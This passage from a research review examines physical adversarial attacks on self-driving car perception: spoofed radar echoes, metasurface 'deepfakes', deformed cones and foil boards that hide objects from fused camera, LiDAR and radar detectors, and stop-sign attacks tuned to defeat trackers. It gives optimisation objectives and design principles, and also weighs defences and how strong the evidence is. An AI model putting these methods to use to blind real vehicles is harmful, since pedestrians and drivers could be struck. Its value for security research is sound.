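In the earlier example of a 1 GHz bandwidth and a 50-microsecond chirp, a 1 MHz shift moves the object's apparent position by 7.5 metres. The device can therefore make its echo appear to come from somewhere else, which no metal tile can do.

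Such devices have a longer history than passive tags. *Who is in Control?* (2020) reports attacks on a test vehicle in which transmitted signals added false obstacles and changed the apparent positions of real ones. It also reports two defences that detected the attacks with very high accuracy. But false signals do not necessarily fool a learned detector. When Zhu and colleagues added a simulated spoofing signal to their radar data, RODNet still found the target car in 85% of frames. They attribute this to the car's own pattern of echoes, which the false signal leaves intact.

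Programmable metasurfaces fall between passive objects and transmitters. They are panels of many small reflecting elements whose response a computer can switch. They do not generate a wave of their own, but they can change the reflected one from moment to moment. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026), Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues used a panel of 256 elements, each of which reflects the wave either unchanged or inverted. The received signal is then

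H = H_static + H_event + Σ r_k · H_k, with r_k = +1 or −1,

where H_static comes from the room, H_event from any real movement and H_k from element k. The attacker looks for a sequence of settings that makes the last term imitate the missing H_event, such as the reflections from a person walking. With 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, trying them all is impossible. Kortz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the effect of a setting and used its gradients to search.

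This experiment used Wi-Fi at about 5 GHz, which some systems use to detect people indoors, and not vehicle radar. In one test, a classifier distinguished five activities, including walking, clapping and sitting down. It identified 92% of real recordings correctly and assigned 58% of the imitations to the activity the attacker intended, compared with 20% by chance. The latter figure fell from 58% to 19% when the researchers shuffled the imitations in time, so the classifier was responding to the imitated movement and not just to the presence of the panel. The 58% rate required an extra antenna in the victim's room. The rate was 34% when the attacker had to prepare everything in a replica of the room.

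In another test, Kortz and colleagues used the panel to imitate stationary objects. They measured the reflections of two cardboard sheets with metal tape and of an irregular metal object, then found one fixed panel setting to imitate each. Across seven receiving antennas, each imitation matched its target more closely than any two of the real objects matched each other. A flat panel can therefore return nearly the same echo as an object of a completely different shape, at least in the frequency band and directions tested.

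Kortz and colleagues distinguish these imitations from adversarial examples because a perfect imitation produces the same measurement as the real event and would mislead even a flawless model. Retraining, which helped against TileMask, could not help against a perfect imitation and would do little against a phantom car in a mirror.

The imitations are imperfect, and they became less accurate when one setting of the panel had to match the victim's measurements across more antennas and a wider band of frequencies. The panel also has to be near the sensing devices, works only in its own frequency band and needs new settings if the room changes. Kortz and colleagues therefore recommend using more antennas, taking less noisy measurements and hopping to frequencies that the panel cannot control.

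*A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) traces the problem to the assumption that every reflection is natural. It recommends checking whether an object stays consistent across time, viewpoints and frequencies. Physics suggests that different checks suit different objects. A tilted metal tile reflects the wave in another direction and absorbs little of it, so a second radar in another position may receive a strong echo. An absorber weakens the echo in every direction, but each material absorbs well only in a limited band, so a radar at a sufficiently different frequency has a better chance of detecting what is behind it.

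## Does combining several sensors stop these attacks?

Sensor fusion combines data or detections from several sensors into a single result. It can stop an attack that affects only one sensor, if the system relies on a sensor that the attack doesn't affect. It protects less well against changes to an object's shape, because these alter both the camera's pixels and the LiDAR's points. Researchers have hidden objects from two or three kinds of sensor at once, though mostly in simulation or in a few staged drives.

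### The argument for fusion

A printed patch on a van may mislead a camera, but the LiDAR still measures almost the same surface. If the system accepts an object whenever either sensor detects it, the LiDAR detection alone will make the car brake. Cao and colleagues (2021) state the general assumption that as long as one sensor is unaffected, some fusion method could use it to correct the error.

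Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss an object in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, then

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) · P(LiDAR misses) = 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.25%.

The calculation works for causes such as glare, which affects the camera far more than the LiDAR. But an object designed to mislead both sensors can raise both miss rates at once. If each rate rises to 90%, both sensors miss the object in 81% of frames, even if their misses are otherwise independent.

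If a system accepts every detection from either sensor, one false detection is enough to stop the car. A system that requires both sensors to agree is harder to fool with a phantom object, but an attacker can hide a real object from it by fooling either sensor. With two sensors, no fixed rule fully protects against both kinds of attack.

Fusion systems also differ in where they combine the data. Apollo and Autoware run a separate detector for each sensor and merge the results with hand-written rules. In learned fusion, a neural network combines intermediate data from the sensors and produces a single set of detections. Cascaded systems use one sensor's detections to decide where to search in the other's data, so they may never examine an object that the first sensor misses.

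Researchers recommend sensor fusion more often than they test it. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 propose defences that use several sensors, but only 6 attacked the fusion stage. These proposals often lack evidence that the defence would stop the attack in question.

### One shape against two sensors

Cao and colleagues called their 2021 attack MSF-ADV, after multi-sensor fusion. They started with the mesh of an ordinary object and moved its vertices without changing its colour. One simulator computed the LiDAR points from the mesh, and another rendered the camera image from the same mesh. The researchers used the measured positions of the two sensors on the car so that the points and the image showed the object in the same place.

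Let S be the original shape and S′ the altered one. In simplified form, the attack solves

minimise over S′: E[C_camera(t(S′)) + C_LiDAR(t(S′))] + λ · L_r(S′, S),

where t is a random shift and rotation of the object, E is the average over these changes, and each C is a detector's confidence that an object is there. L_r combines the smoothness penalty from *MeshAdv* with a term that keeps the object from extending below the road. No vertex could move more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

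The fusion rules have no usable derivative, so the attack lowers the confidence of both detectors before their results reach the rules. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, in which case no rule that only merges detections could recover it.

Cao and colleagues tested four pairings of a LiDAR model, from Apollo 2.5 or 5.5, with a camera model, either Apollo 5.5's own or YOLOv3, which Autoware used. They inserted a one-metre traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 metres ahead of the vehicle. The systems detected every unaltered object. Both detectors missed the altered cone and bench in all 100 scenes, and the altered toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the pairing.

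The optimisation moved almost every vertex as far as the limit of 2 centimetres per axis allowed. The average displacement was 3.25 to 3.46 centimetres, and the maximum possible was 3.46. With a limit of 1 centimetre per axis, the cone attack still succeeded in 93% of scenes, and with half a centimetre it succeeded in 76%. Half a centimetre is less than the usual range noise of an automotive LiDAR, so the 76% figure may not hold for a real object.

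As a useful control for the exact shape, the study tested random displacements of about the same average size. These hid the cone from both detectors in only 8% of scenes, compared with 100% for the optimised shape. Random but smooth dents would have been a fairer comparison, because the optimised surface is smooth and random noise moves neighbouring vertices independently. A genetic algorithm succeeded in 9% of scenes, even though it tried twice as many shapes as the gradient method.

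Optimising the cone over different positions raised the attack's success rate from about 80% to about 96% at random positions between 5 and 35 metres ahead of the car. The positions varied by only 10 centimetres to either side of the lane's centre, so the test covers a car driving straight at the cone but not one passing it.

Shapes made for one pair of detectors succeeded against other pairs about 75% of the time on average. In most of these tests, only one of the two models changed, so the attacker still had full knowledge of the other. The main attack was white-box and optimised the shape separately for each scene. An attacker who needed one cone to work on any road would have a harder task.

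### Printed objects and simulated crashes

The evidence from real sensors is narrower than the results on KITTI. Cao and colleagues printed an altered cube with 75-centimetre edges and drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR around it. Apollo 2.5's LiDAR model missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. This result is stronger than that of the earlier LiDAR-Adv drive, where the detector missed the plain box a third of the time. However, the researchers did not test the camera or fusion in this experiment, because they had lost access to the car by the time they wanted to do so.

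The researchers therefore built a miniature road from printed paper and placed a cone on it, at a scale of 1:6.67. They recorded the cone from about 45 centimetres away with a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR, then enlarged the point cloud to full size. The altered cone escaped both detectors at 18 of 20 positions with the Apollo 5.5 models, and at 17 of 20 with the older LiDAR model, for which it had not been optimised. The systems detected an ordinary cone at 19 and 16 of the same positions, respectively.

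This is a real test of both sensors, but enlarging the point cloud also enlarges its errors. One centimetre of range noise becomes nearly 7 centimetres at full scale, more than the deformation allowed in the main tests. The ordinary cone controls for this only partly, because its detection rates do not show whether the LiDAR or the camera detected it. The distance also corresponds to only about 3 metres on a real road, less than half the braking distance the researchers assumed for a car at 25 miles per hour.

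The collision result comes from the driving simulator LGSVL, where Apollo 5.0 drove at 30 kilometres per hour along a single-lane road with a cone in the middle. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped before the ordinary cone in all 100. Both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame. The runs show that the detection failure affects the vehicle's driving decisions. But they repeat one scene with small random variations, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 collisions on different roads would be.

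The altered cone also did not look especially suspicious. In a survey of 105 people with driving experience, about 60% accepted it as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the ordinary one. Fewer accepted either of two cones with common kinds of damage.

### Defences against the altered cone

The attack works only if both detectors miss the object, so fixing either one would stop it. Cao and colleagues first tried to disrupt the deformation by slightly degrading the sensor data. They reduced the data's numerical precision, smoothed it by replacing values with local medians, compressed the images as JPEGs, and passed them through a neural network trained to reconstruct ordinary images. Median smoothing worked best, reducing the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect. Stronger smoothing eventually made the detectors miss the ordinary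 cone too.

Retraining helped about as much. Apollo's training data were not public, so the researchers could retrain only YOLOv3. Adding altered objects to its training data reduced the success of the bench attack to 69%, while adversarial training reduced it only to 95%. To save time, the researchers computed each attack for adversarial training in two optimisation steps, which they think was too few to produce effective shapes.

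A few standard defenses were not enough in these tests, even though the attacker had not adapted to them. Earlier research had already bypassed the same kinds of image filtering with adapted attacks. The weakness may not be permanent, however, since retraining had worked much better against Tu and colleagues' rooftop objects. By April 2021, Cao and colleagues had informed 31 companies of the vulnerability, and 17 had replied and begun to investigate.

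Cao and colleagues also suggested adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at other positions on the car. They expected this to make the attack harder but not impossible, because an object's shape affects radar too.

### Adding radar

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked camera, LiDAR and radar at once. Their object is a flat board with metal foil and a printed colour pattern, so the attack does not rely on shape alone. The pattern misleads the camera, and the board's position adds or blocks LiDAR points in places important for detection. The foil deflects part of the radar wave, as the tiles in TileMask do. The radar attack targets the conventional detection threshold that many cars use, not a neural network.

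The attack treats the radar's detection as a confidence score,

C_radar = 1 / (1 + e^(f_t − f)),

where f is the strength of the echo at the target's distance and f_t is the threshold. The score is 0.5 when the two are equal and falls towards zero as the echo weakens. The optimisation adds this score to those of the camera and LiDAR detectors. It also penalises the number and total area of the boards.

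In the road test, a Lincoln car with a camera, a 32-beam LiDAR and a 77 GHz radar approached a target car from 30 metres to 5 metres. Drones held two boards totalling about a quarter of a square metre. The table gives the share of frames in which each sensor's detector found the target car in the two test scenes.

| | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without boards, 343 frames | 97% | 99% | 100% | – |
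| With boards, 351 frames | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |

The last column accepts a detection from any sensor, which is the rule most favourable to the car. The separate rates of 4% and 7% add up to only slightly more than the combined 10%, so LiDAR and camera both found the car in only about 1% of frames. A rule that required two sensors to agree would therefore have detected the car in almost no frames.

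The remaining detections also came late. No sensor detected the target beyond 15 metres, and at 5 to 10 metres the combined system detected it in 24% of frames. Zhu and colleagues note that tracking software often ignores an object that appears in only a few frames. When they fed the detections into Apollo's planning software, the planned drive ended in a collision in both scenes. Without the boards, the car stopped 8 metres short. The collisions were calculated from the planned drive, and the test car did not hit anything.

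The attack also worked without drones. When the boards were disguised as advertising on the target car, the three detection rates were 6%, 1% and 0%. An observer would have little reason to suspect the boards, because they are part of the car's visible surface.

The road tests did not include plain or randomly placed boards, but a simulation on 100 KITTI scenes did test random placement. Boards at random positions, with their colours, angles and sizes still optimised, hid the car from all three sensors in 1% of scenes, compared with 94% for the full method. The attack therefore depends heavily on where the boards are placed, not just on having shiny, colourful boards near the car. KITTI contains no radar data, so the radar data in this comparison were simulated.

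Zhu and colleagues also retrained the detectors to depend less on the positions that were most harmful in the attack. This reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 50%, and the system still detected every target car when there was no attack. The defence against the altered cone also helped but left a large weakness.

### Fusion inside a neural network

MSF-ADV tested only rule-based fusion. Zhu and colleagues also attacked learned and cascaded systems, again on KITTI scenes with simulated radar. Each system detected every target car before the attack. The researchers then changed the boards' positions, colours and angles separately to estimate how strongly each sensor influenced the final confidence score.

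| Fusion system | Cars detected under attack | LiDAR's influence | Camera's influence | Radar's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 8% | 81% | 19% | – |
| CRFNet | 4% | – | 77% | 23% |
| RadarNet | 2% | 90% | – | 10% |
| LFusion | 0% | – | 31% | 69% |
| RRPN | 0% | – | 1% | 99% |
| HD-FPNet | 10% | 19% | 72% | 9% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that these systems rely mainly on one sensor and use the others as support. The three sensors had much more even influence, at 28% to 37% each, in a system that merges finished detections.

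The estimates for LiDAR are probably too high, because Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect of moving a board to LiDAR, but a moved board also covers different pixels and blocks different radar echoes. In their tests of separate detectors, moving the boards affected the camera and radar scores more than the LiDAR score. The RRPN figure does not have this problem, because that system has no LiDAR and the comparison involves only colours and angles.

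If a learned system relies heavily on one sensor, an attacker may not need to fool the others. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked camera-LiDAR fusion models through the camera alone. They chose the camera because it is cheaper to attack, although fusion models are thought to depend on it less. The LiDAR data stay correct in such an attack, but the network may not give them enough weight.

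*Agent-OBJ*, a November 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, tested an attack on MambaFusion, a newer learned camera-LiDAR model, together with the camera detector YOLOv10x. The attack inserted simulated pedestrians 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car in 50 nuScenes frames. A language model proposed changes to a text description of the pedestrian, and a generator produced the figure, varying both its shape and appearance. The attack was black-box, meaning the search used only the detectors' boxes and confidence scores.

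Adding up confidence scores, as MSF-ADV does, can reward the wrong result. Suppose both detectors discard anything below 0.5. Scores of 0.1 and 0.6 have a lower sum than 0.4 and 0.4, but only the second pair hides the object from both. Li and colleagues therefore penalise a score s only by the amount that it exceeds the detector's threshold θ:

φ(s) = max(s − θ, 0).

Once one detector misses the object, lowering that detector's score further doesn't help the attack, so the search can target the other detector. The table shows how often the detectors missed the pedestrian.

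| Pedestrian | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Random changes | 14.1% | 35.0% | 13.9% |
| Optimised against camera detector | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| Optimised against fusion detector | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Optimised against both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

The third row supports the argument for fusion. A figure that fooled the camera detector in 78% of cases barely affected the fusion detector, which had already missed 20% of the unoptimised pedestrians. But when the search targeted the fusion detector directly, it succeeded more often than it had against the camera detector.

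The comparison is somewhat unfair to fusion, because the camera detector only had to place a rectangle in the image, while the fusion model had to place a 3D box with an IoU above 0.5. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres wide, a sideways error of 20 centimetres reduces the IoU to 0.5. Some of the 96% may therefore be pedestrians that the model detected slightly out of place.

The same figures also fooled BEVFusion in 98.7% of cases without further optimisation. On KITTI, which uses different sensors, both detectors missed them in 58.9% of cases. The attack evidently does not depend on one network or one set of recordings. It has not yet been tried with a real figure in front of real sensors.

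### What an additional sensor adds

Fusion helps most when the car uses a sensor the attacker hasn't prepared for. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier attack that hides a car from cameras and LiDAR with a printed object on its roof. In their simulation, the camera detected the car in 1% of scenes and the LiDAR in 51%, but the radar detected it every time. The attack therefore never succeeded against a system that accepted a detection from any one of the three sensors.

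The attacker had to add metal and control its angle and position to overcome the radar. *Agent-OBJ* gives a rough measure of how much harder fusion makes an attack. Optimising against the camera detector alone fooled it in 78% of cases, while the joint attack still fooled both detectors in 64%.

More sensors of the same kind may add little, because they share the same weakness. Every camera that has a camouflaged car in view records the same misleading paint. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) attacked models that combine several cameras into one view of the surroundings. A camouflage pattern reduced the detection score of one such model, BEVFormer, from 0.618 to 0.191. Further training on examples of the attack raised the score to 0.615, so in this case it helped far more than the extra cameras had.

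Different kinds of sensor can share a weakness. A mirror that makes a LiDAR detect a phantom car also shows a camera a reflected car in nearly the same position, so agreement between the two would not prove that the road ahead is blocked. Adding a third sensor allows majority voting, which prevents one fooled or blinded sensor from creating a false detection or hiding a real object. But an attacker can still succeed by fooling two of the three, and an object with an altered shape can already fool both a camera and a LiDAR.

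## Do shape attacks show that adversarial examples are physically real?

Shape attacks show that a detector can fail on accurate measurements of a real object, so adversarial examples are more than an artefact of edited pixels. There is much less evidence on whether such an object would make a car on sale today drive dangerously.

### The sceptical case

To edit pixels, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the model. The survey *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla et al., 2020) excludes such attacks because anyone who can carry one out already has complete access to the system. Ordinary computer security, such as authenticating the camera's data, can prevent these attacks.

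Authentication does not protect against an altered object, because the camera or LiDAR measures the object correctly and the detector misinterprets the measurement. Sceptics therefore have to argue instead that physical alterations may work only from particular distances and angles.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested this with stop signs. They used three standard methods to compute alterations against the detector YOLO, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then calculated a destruction rate, counting only signs that the model recognised when unaltered:

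destruction rate = altered signs recognised again after printing / altered signs that fooled the model as image files.

For the method that worked best at close range, the rate was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 29% of the signs altered by this method and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration no longer made a difference. However, the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left little room to measure the effect of an attack.

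In a parallel test on a sign classifier, one method's alterations worked better from further away. Their destruction rate, the share that no longer fooled the classifier, fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues think this is because the method's pattern was coarser and remained visible at a greater distance.

They also drove a car towards a real stop sign covered with the printed versions. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. A car could therefore ignore the occasional error by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make an object that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions.

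The sceptics had computed each alteration from a single picture. In the same month, Athalye and colleagues published their method of optimising over many views, and later that year they added the turtle that was classified as a rifle from most sides. By December, three of the four sceptics had made physical objects that fooled the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but they needed large, visible alterations to do it (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

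Shape attacks have also passed this test on a small scale. The printed LiDAR-Adv object went undetected in all 36 frames of a drive, so a majority vote across frames would not have corrected the error. However, a complete driving system does more than take a vote across frames, and most attacks fail in at least some frames.

### Is texture the real weakness?

Another way to play down adversarial examples is to treat them as a side effect of how image models learn. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) put elephant skin texture on a photograph of a cat. Although the cat's outline was still visible, a standard network, ResNet-50, classified the image as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Its next two labels were a lemur and a black swan, which left about 0.1% for all other labels, including every kind of cat. People mostly classify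 such pictures by shape. When the researchers trained the same network on pictures with replaced textures, it learned to rely on shape too.

On this view, an adversarial patch is simply a very strong texture, and a model that recognised objects by their shape would resist it.

LiDAR detectors are a good way to test whether physical attacks depend on texture, because researchers can withhold texture from them. In Tu and colleagues' rooftop experiment, four detectors received only the positions of points, yet optimised shapes hid between 32% and 81% of cars from the detectors they were made for, so texture cannot fully explain why physical attacks work.

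*MeshAdv* supports this less clearly, even though its objects had a single colour. Dents create light and dark patterns in a picture, and an image classifier may respond to them much as it does to a printed texture.

The LiDAR results don't show why the detectors fail. A detector could have a geometric version of texture bias, relying on point density and small areas of surface rather than overall shape. Chandorkar and colleagues suspect something similar. The damage done by a plain sphere on a roof suggests that unfamiliar scenes are also part of the problem. Texture bias may still be the main reason stickers and patches fool camera models, since camera and LiDAR models can fail for different reasons.

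### Five levels of evidence

An attack described as "physical" may involve anything from a computer model of an object to a car that fails to brake. The table separates five levels of evidence and shows which levels the main studies reached.

| Level | Shape, position or surface angle | Colour patterns and mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited sensor data | Xiang and colleagues' point clouds | Kurakin and colleagues' image files |
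| 2. Simulated object | *MeshAdv*, Tu and colleagues' rooftop objects, *Agent-OBJ* | Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' car textures |
| 3. Real object, sensor at rest | MSF-ADV's miniature cone, *OBJVanish* | Athalye and colleagues' turtle, Shadow Hack |
| 4. Real object, sensor on a moving vehicle | LiDAR-Adv, MSF-ADV's printed cube, *TileMask*, the cardboard under drones | Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers |
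| 5. Behaviour of a complete system | MSF-ADV's cone, in simulation only | *Seeing is Deceiving*, and the sign attacks described below |

A higher level does not always mean stronger evidence. The repeated, controlled drives in *TileMask* are stronger evidence than a single demonstration with a complete system. MSF-ADV appears at three levels, but with a different object at each.

Level 4 also includes some very slow drives. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test on footage of a pedestrian filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detectors missed the person wearing the patch but found the person holding blank paper, which was a useful control. However, a car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed stops within about 30 centimetres, so it could miss the person in almost every frame and still have time to react.

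### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size altered signs, put them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. From the videos, they measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

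They then let a simulated car drive towards a stop sign and randomly discarded its detections at the measured rates. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and the speed control of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs each. The detectors missed the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never ran it.

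The highest miss rate, 71.2% for stickers against YOLOv2, overstates the stickers' effect. YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres, and its miss rate for that sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%. The stickers therefore added only about 5 percentage points.

The other reason for the harmless result is where the misses happened. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of

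v² / (2a)

to stop. At 35 miles per hour and 6 m/s², that is about 20 metres. The system has to register the sign before then, and anything it sees afterwards comes too late. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the sign under one published attack, and under a version that Wang and colleagues redesigned.

| Distance | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 51.6% | 96.1% |
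| Redesigned attack | 4.3% | 47.2% | 93.4% | 99.7% | 100% |

The original attack works from far away, but by the time the car is 20 to 25 metres from the sign, the detector finds it in most frames and the car still has room to stop.

The redesign, called SysAdv, changes which views the optimisation concentrates on. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the picture with a size of

s = f · L / D,

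where f is the camera's focal length. A car approaching at constant speed therefore records many frames in which the sign is small and few in which it is large. The number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had given all sizes equal weight. SysAdv uses the 1/s² distribution and leaves out distances from which the car could no longer stop.

With both changes, the simulated car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average, counting only speeds at which it stopped for an ordinary sign. For the attack in the table, the rate of running the sign at 35 miles per hour rose from 0% to 100%, although the average miss rate over all distances rose only from 41% to 62%. The zero in the first experiment therefore reflected the limits of those attacks and was not evidence that the car was safe.

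The result also depended on how hard the car braked. At 6 m/s², the car always stopped at the sign. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 m/s², the stopping distance grew to about 36 metres, where the original attack works well. The car then ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's.

### What a tracker does with missed detections

A tracker links detections from frame to frame and estimates where an object should be when the detector misses it. With Apollo's settings, it starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes the track after six misses in a row. If each frame is missed independently with probability q, the chance that six particular frames are all misses is

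q⁶,

or 1.6% for q = 50% and 53% for q = 90%. This is why a detector can miss half of all frames with no effect on the driving. At 20 frames per second, the six misses take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 35 miles per hour covers less than 5 metres.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) likewise found that tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop those that deceive the detector reliably.

The rule for starting a track can help the attacker, though. In the experiment with cardboard under drones, PIXOR still found the target car in about 19% of scans at 5 to 10 metres. At that rate, the chance of four detections in a row is 0.19⁴, or about 0.1%. A tracker with Apollo's settings would probably dismiss these detections as noise, so a car hidden from the start could stay hidden even though the detector sometimes finds it.

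Both calculations assume that frames are independent, as does Wang and colleagues' simulation, which discards detections at random. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames because neighbouring frames look alike. An attack with a 50% miss rate may therefore delete a track more often than the simulation predicts.

The results were less reassuring for pedestrians than for stop signs. The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing a published adversarial T-shirt design in about 47% of runs even before the redesign, and in 82% after it. The comparison did not include an ordinary shirt, so the pattern may not have caused some of these collisions.

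### Signs that production cars remember

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition on the road. The 2024 study of four production models by Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the 2023 simulations, suggests that such successes are hard to repeat. They tested three published attacks, each computed on two substitute models, and drove past every altered sign three times. Only two of the 30 combinations worked. Both succeeded in all three runs, and both involved the stop sign on the same car model. None of the attacks hid a speed-limit sign from that car.

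The team then looked at how the cars store signs. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded to the hidden sign every time. Hiding a sign from such a car therefore requires success at every moment when the car could store it, while making a false sign appear requires success only once. If the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability f_i, the chances are

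hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m).

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding an object succeeds 3% of the time and making one appear succeeds 97% of the time. The team applied a version of these formulas to measured miss rates. One attack that hid a stop sign from its intended detector in 87.1% of frames would succeed on 45.1% of approaches, and another would drop from 47.5% of frames to 5.2% of approaches.

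However, memory does not explain the road-test results very well. The one car model without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car model that two attacks fooled does store signs. The substitute models may have been too different from the cars' own software.

The tests were also run at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop car park, and an attack that failed there might do better on a road. The car can detect a sign from 50 metres away, a distance it covers in about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour and about 3 seconds at 35. If one second of detection is enough for the car to store the sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach 10% of the time at the lower speed and 73% of the time at the higher one.

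A later test fits the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove production cars from two brands past signs made with an image generator, ten times for each scenario. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. Both this study and the 2024 one judged success by the display, so neither shows whether a car would have wrongly braked or driven on.

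Most shape attacks try to hide an object. If the car remembers what it has detected, this is harder than making it detect an object that isn't there. Such memory works better for stop signs, which stay in place, than for pedestrians or other cars.

### How errors fade or grow on the way to the brakes

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers and traced how a sensor error would have to pass through tracking, prediction and planning to affect the vehicle. Researchers had evaluated only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion.

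Real driving software has processing steps that simplified test systems leave out, and these steps can absorb errors. One attack places objects around a parked car so that the victim's software predicts the car will pull out. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not make a prediction for a stationary car. Apollo also smooths the paths of moving objects, and earlier attacks targeted a neural network that it uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings.

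The software that runs after the detector can make small errors worse. In a scene from nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues switched one nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The detector's box was still there, but the tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track. Without a history of movement, the next program made no prediction for the vehicle. A wrong label, which *MeshAdv* and LiDAR-Adv could also produce, might therefore have the same effect as a missed detection. The researchers inserted the wrong labels by hand, so this shows a weakness in the software and not a working physical attack.

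False obstacles need less time to take effect. In one simulation from *Seeing is Deceiving*, a car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill within about a second of a mirror phantom appearing. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which every detection was correct, but ordinary objects at chosen places still made a vehicle brake or take a detour because its planning rules were too cautious.

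### Tests from 2026

Researchers do not appear to have published a test of a shape attack on a production car's complete system. The closest experiments from 2026 mostly used simulators, model cars or research software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign simulations as a reason to test attacks on real hardware, with the vehicle reacting to what it detects.

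*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with an attack on stereo cameras. A stereo camera finds the same feature in two images and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them. Repeating patterns can lead the camera to match the wrong features. On one commercial stereo camera, this made an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The attack also worked on conventional matching software without machine learning, so the fault lies partly in the measurement itself, as it does with mirrors.

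Camouflage attacks still lose some effectiveness when moved from simulation to real objects. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% on a 1:18 model car, lower than in its simulator.

Some newer driving systems replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with one network that turns camera images into a path. These systems may lack the protection that Wang and colleagues found in the tracker. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested several such networks on recorded drives. Separate pixel edits for each frame led to collisions in 38.4% of cases, and a single simulated patch for all frames did so in 13.6%. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that patches can also transfer between these networks. Both studies used colour to alter the camera image. A comparable test of shape would have to show that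 changing an object's shape alters its image enough to move the planned path.
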